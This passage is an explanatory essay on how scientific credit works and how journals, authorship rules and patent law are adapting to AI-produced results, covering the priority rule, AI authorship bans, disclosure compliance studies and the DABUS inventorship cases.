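# How scientific credit and rewards are adapting to discoveries made by AI

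## What is scientific credit, and what does it pay for?

Scientific credit is public recognition that a person contributed to a result. It comes as authorship, citations, prizes and, occasionally, a theorem or unit of measurement named after the scientist. Careers, funding and honours depend on it. Scientists mostly follow a priority rule, which gives all or most of the credit to whoever made a result public first. A team that publishes the same finding a month later gets little.

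These customs developed over several centuries for results that people produced. AI systems now produce some results, including, in 2026, proofs about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Much of this work comes from AI agents, systems that carry out many steps of a task by themselves, using tools such as code or search. An agent can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again, and its operator can run thousands of copies at once. Whether the customs still make sense for such results depends on what they were for, and sociologists, economists and philosophers have given rather different answers.

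### The coin of recognition

In his 1957 essay "Priorities in Scientific Discovery," the American sociologist Robert Merton asked why scientists, who profess not to care about personal gain, have fought so bitterly over who found what first. He attributed these fights mainly to the value placed on originality in science as an institution, and only a little to vanity. Scientists learn from their peers' recognition that they have been original. Publication also gives the finding away to everyone, so recognition is nearly the only property in it that the discoverer keeps.

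Merton, in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), wrote that science pays its rewards mainly in "the coin of recognition", and went on to ask what the coin buys. Recognition brings better facilities, better facilities make the next discovery easier, and the next discovery brings more recognition. Merton called this cumulative advantage. Six American universities had trained 22 percent of the country's PhDs in the physical and biological sciences, but 69 percent of the PhDs who later won a Nobel prize. (The same universities also attracted the most promising students, so the figure mixes advantage with selection.)

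The "Matthew effect" of the title, named after a line in the Gospel of Matthew, is a distortion in how people assign credit. When a famous scientist and an unknown one write a paper together, or make the same discovery separately, the famous one gets most of the recognition. Merton's evidence came largely from Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who had benefited from the effect and so had no grievance. Although this evidence is testimony rather than measurement, it suggests that credit did not accurately match contribution even before AI.

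### Why only the first gets paid

Merton explained why scientists want credit. The economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David asked why a society would choose to pay them this way. Dasgupta and David (1994), in *Toward a new economics of science*, began from the fact that outsiders find research very costly to monitor. Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996), in *On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge*, set out the resulting argument more or less by elimination:

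- Society can't pay for effort, because nobody can see it. A scientist could slack and claim to have worked hard.
- A flat fee for entering the race doesn't help either, since scientists would collect it whether or not they found anything.
- That leaves payment for results, which other scientists can inspect once someone publishes them.
- Paying the runners-up is risky. After the winner has announced, a loser can copy the result and claim to have reached it independently, and it is often hard to tell how far behind the loser really was.

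So the first scientist to make a discovery gets nearly all the reward. But if scientists were paid only for being first, they would bear all the risk, and few people without private means would take up research. Universities therefore pay a fixed salary, usually for teaching, and reward being first with promotions, prizes and esteem. The economist Kenneth Arrow called the fit between teaching and research "something of a lucky accident".

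The second copy of a discovery is also worth less to everyone else. David (2003), in *The Economic Logic of "Open Science"*, wrote that a mine owner pays about as much for the second ton of coal as for the first, but nobody would pay the same for a second paper that exactly repeats an earlier one. David added that a repetition still helps others judge whether the finding is reliable. Merton saw another use for repetition, since a second version of a discovery may be noticed if the first is not. Repeats are common, and Lord Kelvin alone had a part in at least 32 discoveries that others also made.

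Credit also encourages disclosure. Scientists can claim priority for a finding only by publishing it, which means giving up exclusive possession of it. Barba Navaretti and colleagues call this "a remarkable social innovation". Other incentives can favour secrecy. Bell Laboratories discovered the transistor in December 1947 and kept it secret for about seven months, during which it filed a patent application. By one estimate, some twenty-five organisations could have built a transistor just from knowing it was possible. The two inventors, however, needed a journal paper to establish their scientific priority. Priority doesn't produce full openness, since scientists also withhold partial results for fear that a rival will finish the work.

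### Spreading researchers over methods

The best-known philosophical defence of the seemingly wasteful practice of rewarding only the first researcher to make a discovery is that it spreads researchers over more methods than they would otherwise try.

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists trying to find the structure of a "very important molecule". They can use X-ray crystallography or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that an individual has a better chance with X-rays, so every high-minded chemist uses them, and the community fails because only model-building would have worked. In a neighbouring country, the chemists care only about winning a prize. Some of them notice that the X-ray field is crowded and try building models instead.

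Suppose, for example, that two teams can each choose between methods A and B. Method A succeeds with probability 0.5 if one team works on it and 0.6 if both do. Method B succeeds with probability 0.45 if one team works on it. The first team to succeed gets one unit of credit, and teams that succeed are equally likely to be first.

If both teams work on A, each has an expected credit of half of 0.60, or 0.30. If one team moves to B, it succeeds with probability 0.45. Assuming the two methods succeed or fail independently, A fails in half of those cases, and the team on B gets all the credit. In the other half, A also succeeds, and the team on B has an even chance of having been first. Its expected credit is therefore 0.45 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.3375. This is more than 0.30, so the team moves to B.

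| | Team that stays on A expects | Other team expects | Chance that someone succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both on A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| One on A, one on B | 0.3875 | 0.3375 | 0.725 |

The last figure is one minus the chance that both fail, 1 − 0.5 × 0.55. Neither team had to care about that figure. The second team moved to B because credit was scarce. If every team whose method worked got a full unit, a team would expect 0.60 on A and 0.45 on B, and both would stay on A.

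Kitcher's own model is larger and assumes, for simplicity, that the two methods can't both succeed. In one version, the chance that a method works with *n* people on it is *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *p* is the method's maximum chance of success and *k* measures how quickly the chance rises as people are added. With 100 chemists, *p* values of 0.5 and 0.4, and *k* = 0.1, the best split puts about 51 chemists on the better method. Prize-seekers divide roughly in proportion to the *p* values, so about 56 of them choose it. Either split gives about a 0.89 chance of success, compared with 0.50 if everyone picks the better method.

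Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, generalised the defence by treating any reward scheme as a way to allocate effort among research programmes. He argues that the priority rule is especially well suited to cases where a second success adds little benefit to society, which he considers typical of science.

Kitcher showed that a large community of prize-seekers can still get stuck on one method, just as the high-minded chemists did. This can happen when another method needs a critical mass of people before it yields anything, because no one gains by switching to it alone. His remedy was a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon object to the models themselves. According to Weisberg's project page *Division of Cognitive Labor*, slightly weakening two key assumptions makes the models behave in qualitatively different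 ways, so they can't show that the priority rule ensures the best allocation. The example above is open to the same objection, since it assumes that both teams know all the odds.

For AI-produced results, the assumption that matters most is Kitcher's that any answer a method delivers is "recognizably either correct or incorrect", so everyone can tell that the first success is real. Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, argues that the defence of the priority rule depends on strong assumptions about whether findings replicate, meaning that they hold up when a study is repeated. He argues that evidence about actual research makes those assumptions doubtful, and that the rule systematically discourages replication. An article in Scientific American adds that a winner-take-all contest can encourage secrecy and sloppy work. These criticisms seem right as far as they go, because the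 rule rewards being first and rewards checking only when it is a way of being first at something else.

### Four jobs for one payment

Credit serves at least four purposes: it motivates work, rewards disclosure, identifies who answers for errors, and signals expertise to employers and funders. The economists and philosophers concentrated on the first two.

Accountability means answering for a work's accuracy and integrity, and being able to bear the consequences if it is wrong. From the name on a paper, readers learn whom to question and whose reputation will suffer. They also rely on names when choosing what to read. In a study of psychologists that Merton cites, the authors' identity accounted for 15 to 23 percent of readers' behaviour in selecting articles. Readers can rely on names too much, as when a committee of the British Association rejected a manuscript by the physicist Lord Rayleigh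 that was missing his name, then found merit in it after learning he had written it.

Employers treat past credit as a signal of future ability, and they give it less weight when they can't tell who did what. One of the laureates in Merton's article said that when a job candidate has published only with well-known senior scientists, employers ask how much of the work was the candidate's own and how the candidate will manage outside that laboratory.

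When one person does all the work, credit can do all four jobs at once, and nobody has much reason to tell them apart. When an AI agent does the work, each job has to be considered separately. The agent doesn't need credit to start working, and it has no career to advance. A company that runs thousands of agents can assign some to each method, much like the "philosopher-monarch" whom Kitcher imagined directing every scientist in the realm. The people and companies behind the agents still respond to credit and decide whether to publish a result or keep it to themselves. They can also answer for errors, at least in principle. But credit works less well as a signal of ability, because a paper that an agent largely produced is weak evidence that the person named on it could have done the work or could tell whether it is right.

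### Learning to check by producing

That last point matters because people have usually learned to check results by trying to produce them.

Most checking in science happens through peer review. A journal editor sends a submitted paper to a few researchers in the same field, who judge, usually without pay, whether it is sound and worth publishing. These referees rarely redo the work. They rely on a sense, learned from their own mistakes, of where arguments or experiments of that kind tend to go wrong. Barba Navaretti and colleagues count such skills as tacit knowledge, which people acquire by experience and pass on by demonstration and personal instruction. They think some of it, such as skill in solving problems, can't be communicated at all. Merton similarly found that 34 of 55 American Nobel laureates had worked as young scientists under earlier laureates, and they said they had mostly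 learned to judge which problems were worth attacking.

So credit for producing results has also indirectly supported a supply of people able to check them. This looks like a second lucky accident of the kind Arrow noticed, and it could stop if machines take over producing the results. In 1994, for reasons unrelated to AI, Dasgupta and David worried more generally that the incentives of science sit in a delicate balance, and that even a minor change, such as training fewer PhD students, might have bad effects that no one intended.

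In mathematics, a computer can do part of the checking through formal verification, which tests whether every step of a proof follows from stated axioms. The usual tool for recent AI proofs is Lean, a programming language and proof checker. Someone writes the theorem in Lean as a formal statement, a person or an AI system writes a proof in the same language, and Lean accepts or rejects the proof. If Lean accepts it, readers no longer need to trust whoever wrote the steps, but they still need a person who understands the subject well enough to judge whether the formal statement expresses the intended claim.

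### Machine contributions before 2020

Mathematicians had to decide how to credit computers long before AI agents existed. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They reduced the problem to well over a thousand cases, far too many for a person to check by hand, and had a computer work through them. Some mathematicians were uneasy about calling this a proof. Appel and Haken still got the credit, because they had devised the argument and the computer had carried out their procedure.

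The Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra from the 1930s, was a harder case because the machine found the argument itself. In 1996 EQP, a program William McCune had written at Argonne National Laboratory, searched for about eight days and found a proof that good mathematicians had failed to find for decades. The proof was short enough for people to follow. McCune published the solution under his own name and described what the program had done.

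Doron Zeilberger, a mathematician at Rutgers University, has instead listed his computer as a co-author since the 1980s, under the name Shalosh B. Ekhad. The name refers to the machine's model, the AT&T 3B1, since "shalosh" and "ekhad" are Hebrew for three and one. Zeilberger meant this fairly seriously, as a claim about how much of the work computers do. But a computer can't benefit from a promotion, and a reader who found a mistake in one of the joint papers would still have had to write to Zeilberger.

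## Can an AI system be an author, and must its work be disclosed?

No major publisher lets researchers name an AI system as an author. AI Usage Cards' *AI Disclosure Policies by Major Journals* (2026), a guide to the rules at 17 publishers and journals and seven conferences, lists no exceptions as of March 2026. Nearly all of these venues also require authors to disclose in the paper which AI systems they used and for what. The ban on AI authors is easy to enforce because anyone can read a byline, but editors usually can't see how authors used AI. Disclosure therefore depends on authors' honesty, and compliance has been poor.

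### The four criteria

Thousands of journals, mostly medical ones, take their definition of an author from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). According to ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must meet all four of these criteria:

| An author must | Can an AI agent do this? |
| --- | --- |
| Contribute substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting the data | Often |
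| Draft the work, or review it critically for important intellectual content | Yes |
| Approve the final version | Only by producing the words |
| Agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work, making sure that someone investigates and resolves any questions about its accuracy or integrity | No |

*JoGH policy on the use of artificial intelligence in scholarly manuscripts* (Marušić, 2023) singled out approval and accountability as the requirements that chatbots fail. ICMJE gives a similar reason for its own ban, that chatbots "cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity, and originality of the work".

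The criteria can exclude people too. ICMJE says that raising money or generally supervising a research group isn't enough to make someone an author. A scientist who pays for an AI agent, gives it a problem and reads the resulting paper may have done little more than that. A strict reading could therefore leave some papers with no author, and defenders of the ban have had to address this problem.

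### How the ban came about

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Three weeks later the journal Oncoscience published Zhavoronkov (2022), *Rapamycin in the context of Pascal's Wager*, with ChatGPT as an author and OpenAI among the affiliations. ChatGPT had answered a prompt asking why taking rapamycin, a drug that extends life in some animals, might be a good bet for people. By late February, Alser and Waisberg (2023), in *Concerns with the Usage of ChatGPT in Academia and Medicine*, had found two journal articles and two preprints that credited ChatGPT as an author. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Academic Publishers Are Missing the Point on ChatGPT* (2023) suggests that some of these bylines were experiments to test the limits of authorship, and adds that few researchers are eager to share credit even with their colleagues.

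Publishers reacted within weeks. In January 2023 Nature and the other Springer Nature journals adopted two principles, reported in *Springer-Nature Sets Policy on Using ChatGPT* (2023) by the National Information Standards Organization (NISO), a US body that sets standards for publishing. The journals would not accept a language model as an author, because "any attribution of authorship carries with it accountability for the work". Researchers who used a language model should document its use in the methods or acknowledgements.

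The Science journals went further and banned all AI-generated text. Their policy, as quoted by the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, made any violation scientific misconduct. Science later dropped the ban on text. By 2024 it was among the publishers that allowed AI tools if authors disclosed them, according to *Cutting-edge AI tools revolutionizing scientific research in life sciences*.

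The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on misconduct and disputes, stated on 13 February 2023 that AI tools can't be authors because "they cannot take responsibility for the submitted work" (COPE, 2023). It added that an AI tool isn't a legal entity, so it can't declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement. Lee (2023), in *Can an artificial intelligence chatbot be the author of a scholarly article?*, added that a chatbot isn't an author in the copyright sense either, because text it produces automatically isn't a copyrighted work under current law. ICMJE issued its own rule in May 2023. The American Mathematical Society adopted COPE's statement word for word for its mathematics journals (AMS, *Use of Artificial Intelligence*).

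Some journals had to correct papers they had already published. In March 2023, the journal Critical Care printed a correction by Salvagno, Taccone and Gerli (2023) to their article *Can artificial intelligence help for scientific writing?* The correction listed only the three humans in the byline and added an acknowledgement that ChatGPT had supported the writing and that the human authors took full responsibility for it.

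*The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research* describes the range of opinion in 2023, from Jenkins and Lin, who argued that an AI system could be an author if it contributed enough, to Thorp, who argued that researchers shouldn't use AI to prepare manuscripts. Most journals took a position between these two, allowing researchers to use AI but requiring them to disclose it and remain responsible for everything in the paper.

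### The rules in late 2026

Since then the ban on AI authors has hardly changed, while disclosure rules have become much more detailed. ICMJE (2024) added guidance on how to acknowledge AI assistance. Authors must describe this assistance in both the cover letter and the paper. Help with writing goes in the acknowledgements, and any use for data collection, analysis or figures goes in the methods.

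ICMJE (2026) announced a new section on AI in its January revision, along with changes to its guidance on scientific misconduct. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* requires reviewers and editors, as well as authors, to disclose which AI tool they used and for what purpose. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* states that nondisclosure "may be construed as misconduct in some circumstances" and bars authors from citing AI-generated material as a primary source.

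The JAMA Network, which publishes JAMA and a group of specialist medical journals, changed its rules in August 2026. RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026) describes three levels of permission:

- Authors can use AI to check grammar and spelling without disclosing it.
- They can use it to prepare the manuscript, search the literature, translate, carry out research or draw graphs of the results, but must disclose this. For manuscript preparation, the statement has to include the software's name, version and manufacturer, the dates of use, and what it did and where.
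- They can't use it to produce references, opinion pieces, letters, online comments or replies to reviewers, even if they disclose it. AI-generated clinical images are also off limits unless they are part of the study's disclosed methods.

Editors had been receiving more papers with convincing references to works that don't exist, and more opinion pieces from people with no expertise in the topic. They evidently decided that disclosing AI use wasn't enough in these cases. The basic principle stayed the same. NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026) quotes the editors as writing that "authors must be responsible for the accuracy of all content submitted to journals".

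### The accountability argument

The bans of 2023 were a response to chatbots that mostly helped with writing. An AI agent that forms a hypothesis, runs the experiments and drafts the paper has a better claim to authorship. Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, reconsidered the question for such agents and reached the same answer. Their argument goes roughly like this:

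1. An author must be morally responsible for the work. If someone can't reproduce the data, or suspects that an image is fake, a person has to answer for it.
2. To be morally responsible for something, one must have helped cause it, be a moral agent, and have had a duty connected with it.
3. A moral agent understands its duties and has an internal motivation to act on them. Current AI agents have neither the understanding nor the motivation.
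4. So AI agents can't be authors, however much of the work they do.

They illustrate the difference between causing something and being responsible for it with the example of a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop. The child caused the damage, but the parent, who should have been watching, is responsible. The scientist who runs an AI agent is in the parent's position. They also argue that because authors must agree to publication, an author must be able to give valid consent, which requires making an informed choice based on one's own values.

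Step 3 is the most open to dispute. Resnik and colleagues support it by arguing that there isn't enough evidence that current agents have the properties required for moral agency, such as a body, consciousness, self-awareness and emotions like guilt. They acknowledge that this is controversial and that some philosophers require less for moral agency.

The ban can also rest on a weaker premise. An AI agent has no job, grant or professional reputation to lose, so it can't bear the consequences of an error. If a journal retracts its paper, the operator can switch to another model. Someone who believes that current systems have a degree of moral agency could accept this and still support the ban. This argument depends on present institutions, and would weaken if AI systems could own property and pay damages. Resnik and colleagues doubt that this will happen soon. They point out that US corporations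 have had legal rights for over 130 years and still can't be inventors under patent law.

For papers with no eligible author, they suggest that people do more of the research, ideally from the beginning. If it's too late for that, someone could audit the data, propose another interpretation or reproduce an experiment. They admit that late involvement is less than ideal.

This solves the accountability problem but may make credit less accurate. Suppose an agent finds a proof and a mathematician spends two weeks checking it. The mathematician has done valuable work and can answer for the paper, but most readers will assume from the byline that the mathematician found the proof. The remedy could also encourage people to add work mainly to qualify as authors.

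Under this scheme, Resnik and colleagues would hold the scientist morally responsible, and perhaps legally liable, if an agent invents data or plagiarises text. US federal rules allow a finding of research misconduct against someone who was reckless, and Resnik and colleagues consider it reckless to conduct research with AI without reviewing the output. They recognise that universities don't usually treat the head of a laboratory this harshly when a student cheats. But the student can be held responsible in that case, whereas nobody would be held responsible for an AI agent's misconduct if the scientist weren't.

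### Human authors who can't answer for their papers

The accountability rule looks harder to defend when it is applied to people. In 2015 two large teams at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, published a joint paper measuring the mass of the Higgs boson, with 5,154 authors. Very few of them could have explained every step. Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, argues that this is normal in modern science, especially in medical research. One co-author may know only how to analyse the data, and another may have run the trial at a single hospital. Often nobody, not even the lead author, understands both the paper's overall contribution and all its parts well enough to vouch for them. If authorship required that, many people would be disqualified along with AI systems.

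ICMJE's wording allows a softer interpretation, in which authors only need to make sure that someone looks into any problems. Levy rejects this as too undemanding because a coordinator who took no part in the research could do it. That rejection seems hasty, since authors must meet all of ICMJE's criteria and the coordinator would fail the one that requires contributing to the research. Under the softer interpretation, all 5,154 physicists can be authors, but an AI agent still can't. The agent may be able to answer technical questions about the work, perhaps better than the person who ran the agent, but nobody can hold it to a promise to follow up on errors.

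Levy sees three ways forward:

- **Drop accountability.** Anyone who makes a substantial intellectual contribution is an author. AI systems could then qualify, and some already would.
- **Enforce it strictly.** Only people who can vouch for the whole paper are authors. Others get a lesser status, which Levy calls "authorship-lite". Many large studies would have no authors.
- **Apply it locally.** Authors answer only for what they contributed themselves. This fits what journals already do, and it excludes AI systems, since they can't answer even for their own part.

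Local accountability is the most practical of these, but if each person answers only for their own part, nobody answers for the work of an AI agent, which may be much of the total. Journals have to add a rule that makes some person responsible for that work. ICMJE does this by holding humans responsible for any submitted material that involved AI.

Deceased authors are another awkward case. The mathematician Paul Erdős died in 1996, but a paper he wrote with Steve Butler and Ronald Graham appeared in 2015. Erdős couldn't approve the final version or respond to a reader who found a mistake. Journals commonly accept such bylines, with a note that the author has died, which raises the question of whether they should also make an exception for an AI agent. The cases differ because the dead author could take responsibility for their share while alive, and usually did, and because living co-authors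 can answer for the rest. Still, the practice shows that scientists sometimes use a byline purely to record who contributed, and few people object.

Papers commonly list honorary authors, people who get credit for work they didn't do, such as a department head whose name goes on every paper. Wislar and colleagues surveyed authors at six leading medical journals and reported in the BMJ in 2011 that about 18 percent of articles had honorary authors and about 8 percent had ghost authors, who did enough work to qualify but weren't named. Resnik and colleagues reply that authorship rules have always been hard to police, but that this never made honorary or ghost authorship acceptable. They also reject the idea that an uncredited AI system is a ghost author, because that assumes it has the same claims to recognition as a person.

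The reply is a fair defence of the rule, but the survey still weakens any claim that bylines reliably show who did what. The department head named as an honorary author contributed nothing but can lose a reputation over the paper, while an AI agent may have done most of the work and has no reputation to lose.

### Recording contributions separately

If a byline can't show both who did the work and who answers for it, journals could record the two separately. Many already have a way to do this in CRediT, the Contributor Roles Taxonomy, a list of 14 roles that became a US standard in 2022. The roles include conceptualisation, formal analysis, software, validation, supervision and writing the original draft. A journal can also record whether a person's part in each role was leading, equal or supporting.

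CRediT was meant for people, but the same format could cover AI systems. For the proof described above, a statement could credit a named model with formal analysis and the mathematician with conceptualisation and validation. Readers would then know from the byline whom to question, and an employer could see from the list of roles that this person had checked the proof rather than found it. ICMJE encourages journals to publish individual contributions and says that this removes much of the ambiguity about contributions, but notes that it doesn't settle how much contribution is enough to make someone an author. Authors also report their own roles, and have an interest in making them look large.

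Resnik and colleagues suggest giving each AI research agent an identifier, somewhat like the ORCID numbers that distinguish researchers with similar names. Other scientists could then see whether one agent's papers tended to contain a particular kind of error. Like the serial number on a microscope, the identifier wouldn't imply authorship. But developers keep updating their systems, so it's unclear when an agent becomes a different one and needs a new identifier.

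In 2025 James Zou of Stanford University and colleagues took the opposite approach with Agents4Science, an online conference held on 22 October that required each paper to have an AI system as its first author, with people as co-authors. AI systems reviewed the submissions, and human experts then assessed the leading ones. The conference accepted 48 of roughly 250 complete submissions. Authors had to report how much of each stage the AI had done, and their answers suggested that people contributed more to the ideas and AI more to the analysis and writing.

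The papers got a mixed reception. Risa Wechsler, a Stanford astrophysicist who helped review them, thought the ones she saw were technically correct but not interesting or important. Min Min Fong, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, had used AI to study car towing in San Francisco. It helped with the computation but kept giving the wrong date for a change in the city's towing fee rules, a mistake Fong found by checking the original source.

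AI agents have improved greatly since then, so those papers are a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026. The conference is more informative about authorship. Listing the AI system as first author made its share of the work visible, which ordinary journals don't do. But people still had to find the errors, and the human co-authors still had to take responsibility for the papers. The accountability rule exists to ensure that someone takes that responsibility, so the conference was less of an alternative to the rule than it seemed.

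### How many authors disclose?

In the largest study of compliance, *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing* (2025), Yongyuan He and Yi Bu examined 5,114 journals and more than 5.2 million papers. About 70 percent of the journals had adopted an AI policy, usually one that required disclosure. But AI-assisted writing grew rapidly, and He and Bu found no significant difference between journals with a policy and those without. They also searched the full text of a smaller set of papers, and of the roughly 75,000 published since 2023, only 76 (0.1 percent) explicitly disclosed AI use.

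That figure probably makes compliance look somewhat worse than it was, though no plausible correction would close a gap this large. Many of the papers came from the early part of the period, when fewer researchers used AI and fewer journals had rules. Statistical methods for detecting AI-assisted writing also can't distinguish a rewritten paragraph from light language editing, which some journals don't require authors to disclose.

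More authors disclose when someone asks them directly. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, a study of 13 JAMA Network journals by Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, reports that the network's journals have asked every author and reviewer about AI use since 2023. Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026), a blog post about two research letters on submissions to JAMA Network and BMJ journals, gives disclosure rates of 3.3 to 5.7 percent. At the JAMA Network, 68 percent of those who disclosed had used AI to correct or refine their language. Editage's *2026 AI Guidelines from JAMA* (2026) cites an estimate that 89 to 90 percent of biomedical papers showed signs of AI-assisted writing by the end of 2025. The disclosure rates and this estimate cover different journals and dates, so the difference between them isn't an exact measure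 of how many authors hide their use.

Mathematicians appear to disclose much more. *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026), by Hendrik De Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University, examines new papers on arXiv, where mathematicians usually post their work before a journal reviews it. It covers every new submission from 14 to 18 September 2026 in the classical analysis and representation theory categories, including papers cross-listed from other categories. The sample contains 152 papers, 76 in each category, by around 300 authors.

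| AI statement in the paper | Papers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85 | 55.9% |
| Authors used no AI | 6 | 3.9% |
| Authors used AI only for language, typesetting or figures | 8 | 5.3% |
| Authors used AI for the mathematics | 53 | 34.9% |

The two categories had nearly the same results. If the statements were accurate, between 35 and about 91 percent of the papers involved AI in the mathematics, depending on how many of the 85 papers without a statement used it. De Bie thinks 35 percent is probably an underestimate.

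It's hard to know how typical this was, because the count covers one week in two fields. That week came just after OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, when mathematicians were thinking about AI more than usual. How researchers used AI may also affect whether they disclosed it. A mathematician whose AI system proved a lemma has a fairly clear contribution to report, while a medical researcher who asked a chatbot to improve a paragraph may not think that worth mentioning.

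De Bie then wrote individually to the authors, asking those without a statement to add one even if they had used no AI. He received 33 replies, some of them AI-generated. Several authors promised to add a statement when they revised their papers, and an arXiv editor promised to look into the matter. One author reported that AI had found a connection they had missed between their doctoral thesis and another of their papers. Some refused to name the model they had used. All the exchanges were friendly, so it seems that at least some authors had left out a statement from habit rather than to hide anything, though people who were hiding something would have been less likely to reply.

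### Why authors stay silent

Some authors don't know what they are supposed to report, and others fear that editors will judge their work unfairly, according to RheumNow. Experiments suggest that the fear is reasonable. *The transparency dilemma* (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, reports 13 experiments in which participants judged people or organisations, including professors, analysts, managers and investment funds, that did or didn't disclose using AI. Disclosure consistently reduced trust, across different wordings and whether it was voluntary or mandatory. The effect was weaker, but still present, among participants who felt positively about technology.

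Trust fell even further when a third party exposed the AI use. Authors who think only of their reputation therefore weigh a small, certain loss from disclosure against a larger, uncertain one from exposure. If disclosure does damage *d* to their reputation, exposure does damage *e*, and the chance of exposure is *q*, silence is the better choice whenever *q* × *e* is less than *d*. For instance, if exposure does three times as much harm as disclosure, silence is better when the chance of exposure is below one in three. In practice the chance is probably far lower, since nobody can reliably tell AI-generated text from human writing.

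Schilke and Reimann didn't study scientists reading research papers, so the effect could be larger or smaller for them. For policy, it matters more that disclosing AI use lowers trust than by how much. Rules that threaten a misconduct finding, such as ICMJE's, increase the penalty for hiding AI use, but they do little if authors are almost never caught. Universal disclosure wouldn't remove the loss of trust either, but honest authors would no longer be the only ones to suffer it.

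### The case for detailed, mandatory disclosure

William Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, argues in *On AI Disclosures* (2026) that journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences should urgently require detailed disclosure of AI use. He observes that mathematics avoided the crisis over irreproducible results in psychology and medicine because proofs back its results. Mathematicians have therefore seldom had to treat research ethics as a central issue, but he thinks AI may force them to.

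His urgency came from serving on the programme committee of SODA 2027, a leading algorithms conference, which received about 50 percent more submissions than expected. Of the 42 papers he had to review, at least 12 were of low quality and relied heavily on AI. Half of those were obviously bad, but the rest were harder to spot, and one got positive scores from experts who had read its polished opening pages without noticing that the later proofs had no substance. Like most conferences in the field, SODA doesn't require reviewers to read past the first ten pages. A proof protects readers only if someone checks it, and these reviewers had partly relied on the assumption that no one would write forty careful-looking pages without real content.

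In one case, the authors admitted that they had never read their own submission. An AI system had written all of it. The authors wanted to test whether such papers could get past human reviewers, and they planned to use the reviewers' comments to train the system further. The reviewers had apparently not agreed to this.

SODA already required authors to disclose AI use, but Kretschmer considers its policy too vague to have been useful. People who broke it wasted a lot of reviewer time and rarely faced any penalty, and only a few well-meaning authors gave enough detail to help. He takes this as a reason for more precise rules, though he doesn't claim that disclosure would solve every problem. SODA's experience is also evidence that rules alone won't be enough, since people who don't read their own papers are unlikely to describe honestly how they produced them. A clear requirement would mainly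 help honest authors know what to write and give a committee firmer grounds for rejecting a paper when it finds a false or missing statement.

Resnik and colleagues say that disclosing AI use supports fair credit, helps others evaluate and reproduce the work, leaves a record for any later investigation, and promotes trust. A statement that the authors "used AI tools" does almost none of this because it lacks detail. A reviewer who knows that a model proved a particular lemma can check that lemma more carefully. De Bie recommends that authors name the models, say which sections or theorems the models contributed to, and explain whether they helped to explore, prove or review. He also recommends disclosing funding from AI companies and early access to their models.

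De Bie's advice to state explicitly when no AI was used may be just as useful. Without a statement, readers can't tell whether the authors used no AI, forgot to disclose that they had, or chose to hide it. Springer has told the editors of one mathematics journal that it will require AI statements for all new submissions by the end of 2026. Authors who want to hide their AI use would then have to make a false statement, which a journal can more easily treat as misconduct than an omission.

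## Can an AI system be an inventor?

Every major patent system whose courts have ruled on the question requires inventors to be human. Journals bar AI authors because an AI system can't be held accountable, while the concern in patent law is that everyone else's rights to an invention derive from the inventor. Courts have mostly settled whether an applicant can name an AI system as the inventor. It is much less clear how much a person must contribute when an AI system did most of the work, and the US patent office changed its answer to that question in November 2025.

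### What a patent gives, and to whom

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually for up to 20 years after the application. In return, the applicant has to publish a description that would let someone skilled in the field make and use the invention. Each patent ends with numbered claims, which define what the owner controls. One claim might cover a molecule and another a way of making it.

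Patents didn't always go to inventors. English monarchs granted monopolies on goods such as salt and vinegar, often to favourites at court. Parliament banned most of these grants in 1623 but made an exception for inventors of new products, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Inventorship* (2026), a survey by the World Intellectual Property Organization, the UN agency for patents and copyright. Other countries later built their patent systems around the inventor too.

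The right to a patent normally starts with the inventor, who often transfers it by contract. A chemist at a drug company, for example, has usually agreed to assign any inventions to the employer, which then applies for the patent as the chemist's successor. Many countries also have special rules for employees' inventions. But if no person invented a molecule, there is no inventor's right for the company to take over.

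Inventors also get recognition, which they keep even after selling the patent. Since 1934 the Paris Convention, an international treaty, has given them the right to be named in the patent. Delegates adopted that right without opposition, but they left out pay because they couldn't agree on whether employees should be paid for their inventions. In the United States, inventors must normally sign a statement that they believe they are the original inventors, and making a deliberately false statement is a crime.

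### The DABUS cases

Stephen Thaler, an American AI developer, tested these rules with a system called DABUS (Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience). Starting in 2018, Thaler applied for patents on a food container with a fractal surface and on a flashing light meant to attract attention. The applications named DABUS as the only inventor, and Thaler claimed the patents as the system's owner. By August 2026, the applications had reached patent offices or courts in 16 countries and the European Patent Office.

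| Where | Leading decision | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| European Patent Office | Legal Board of Appeal, 21 December 2021 | Under the European Patent Convention, an inventor must be a person with legal capacity |
| Australia | Full Court of the Federal Court, 13 April 2022 | The right to a patent has to begin with a human inventor |
| United States | Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, 5 August 2022 | Congress defined an inventor as an "individual", which means a human being |
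| United Kingdom | Supreme Court, 20 December 2023 | An inventor must be a human being, and owning a machine gives no right to patent its output |
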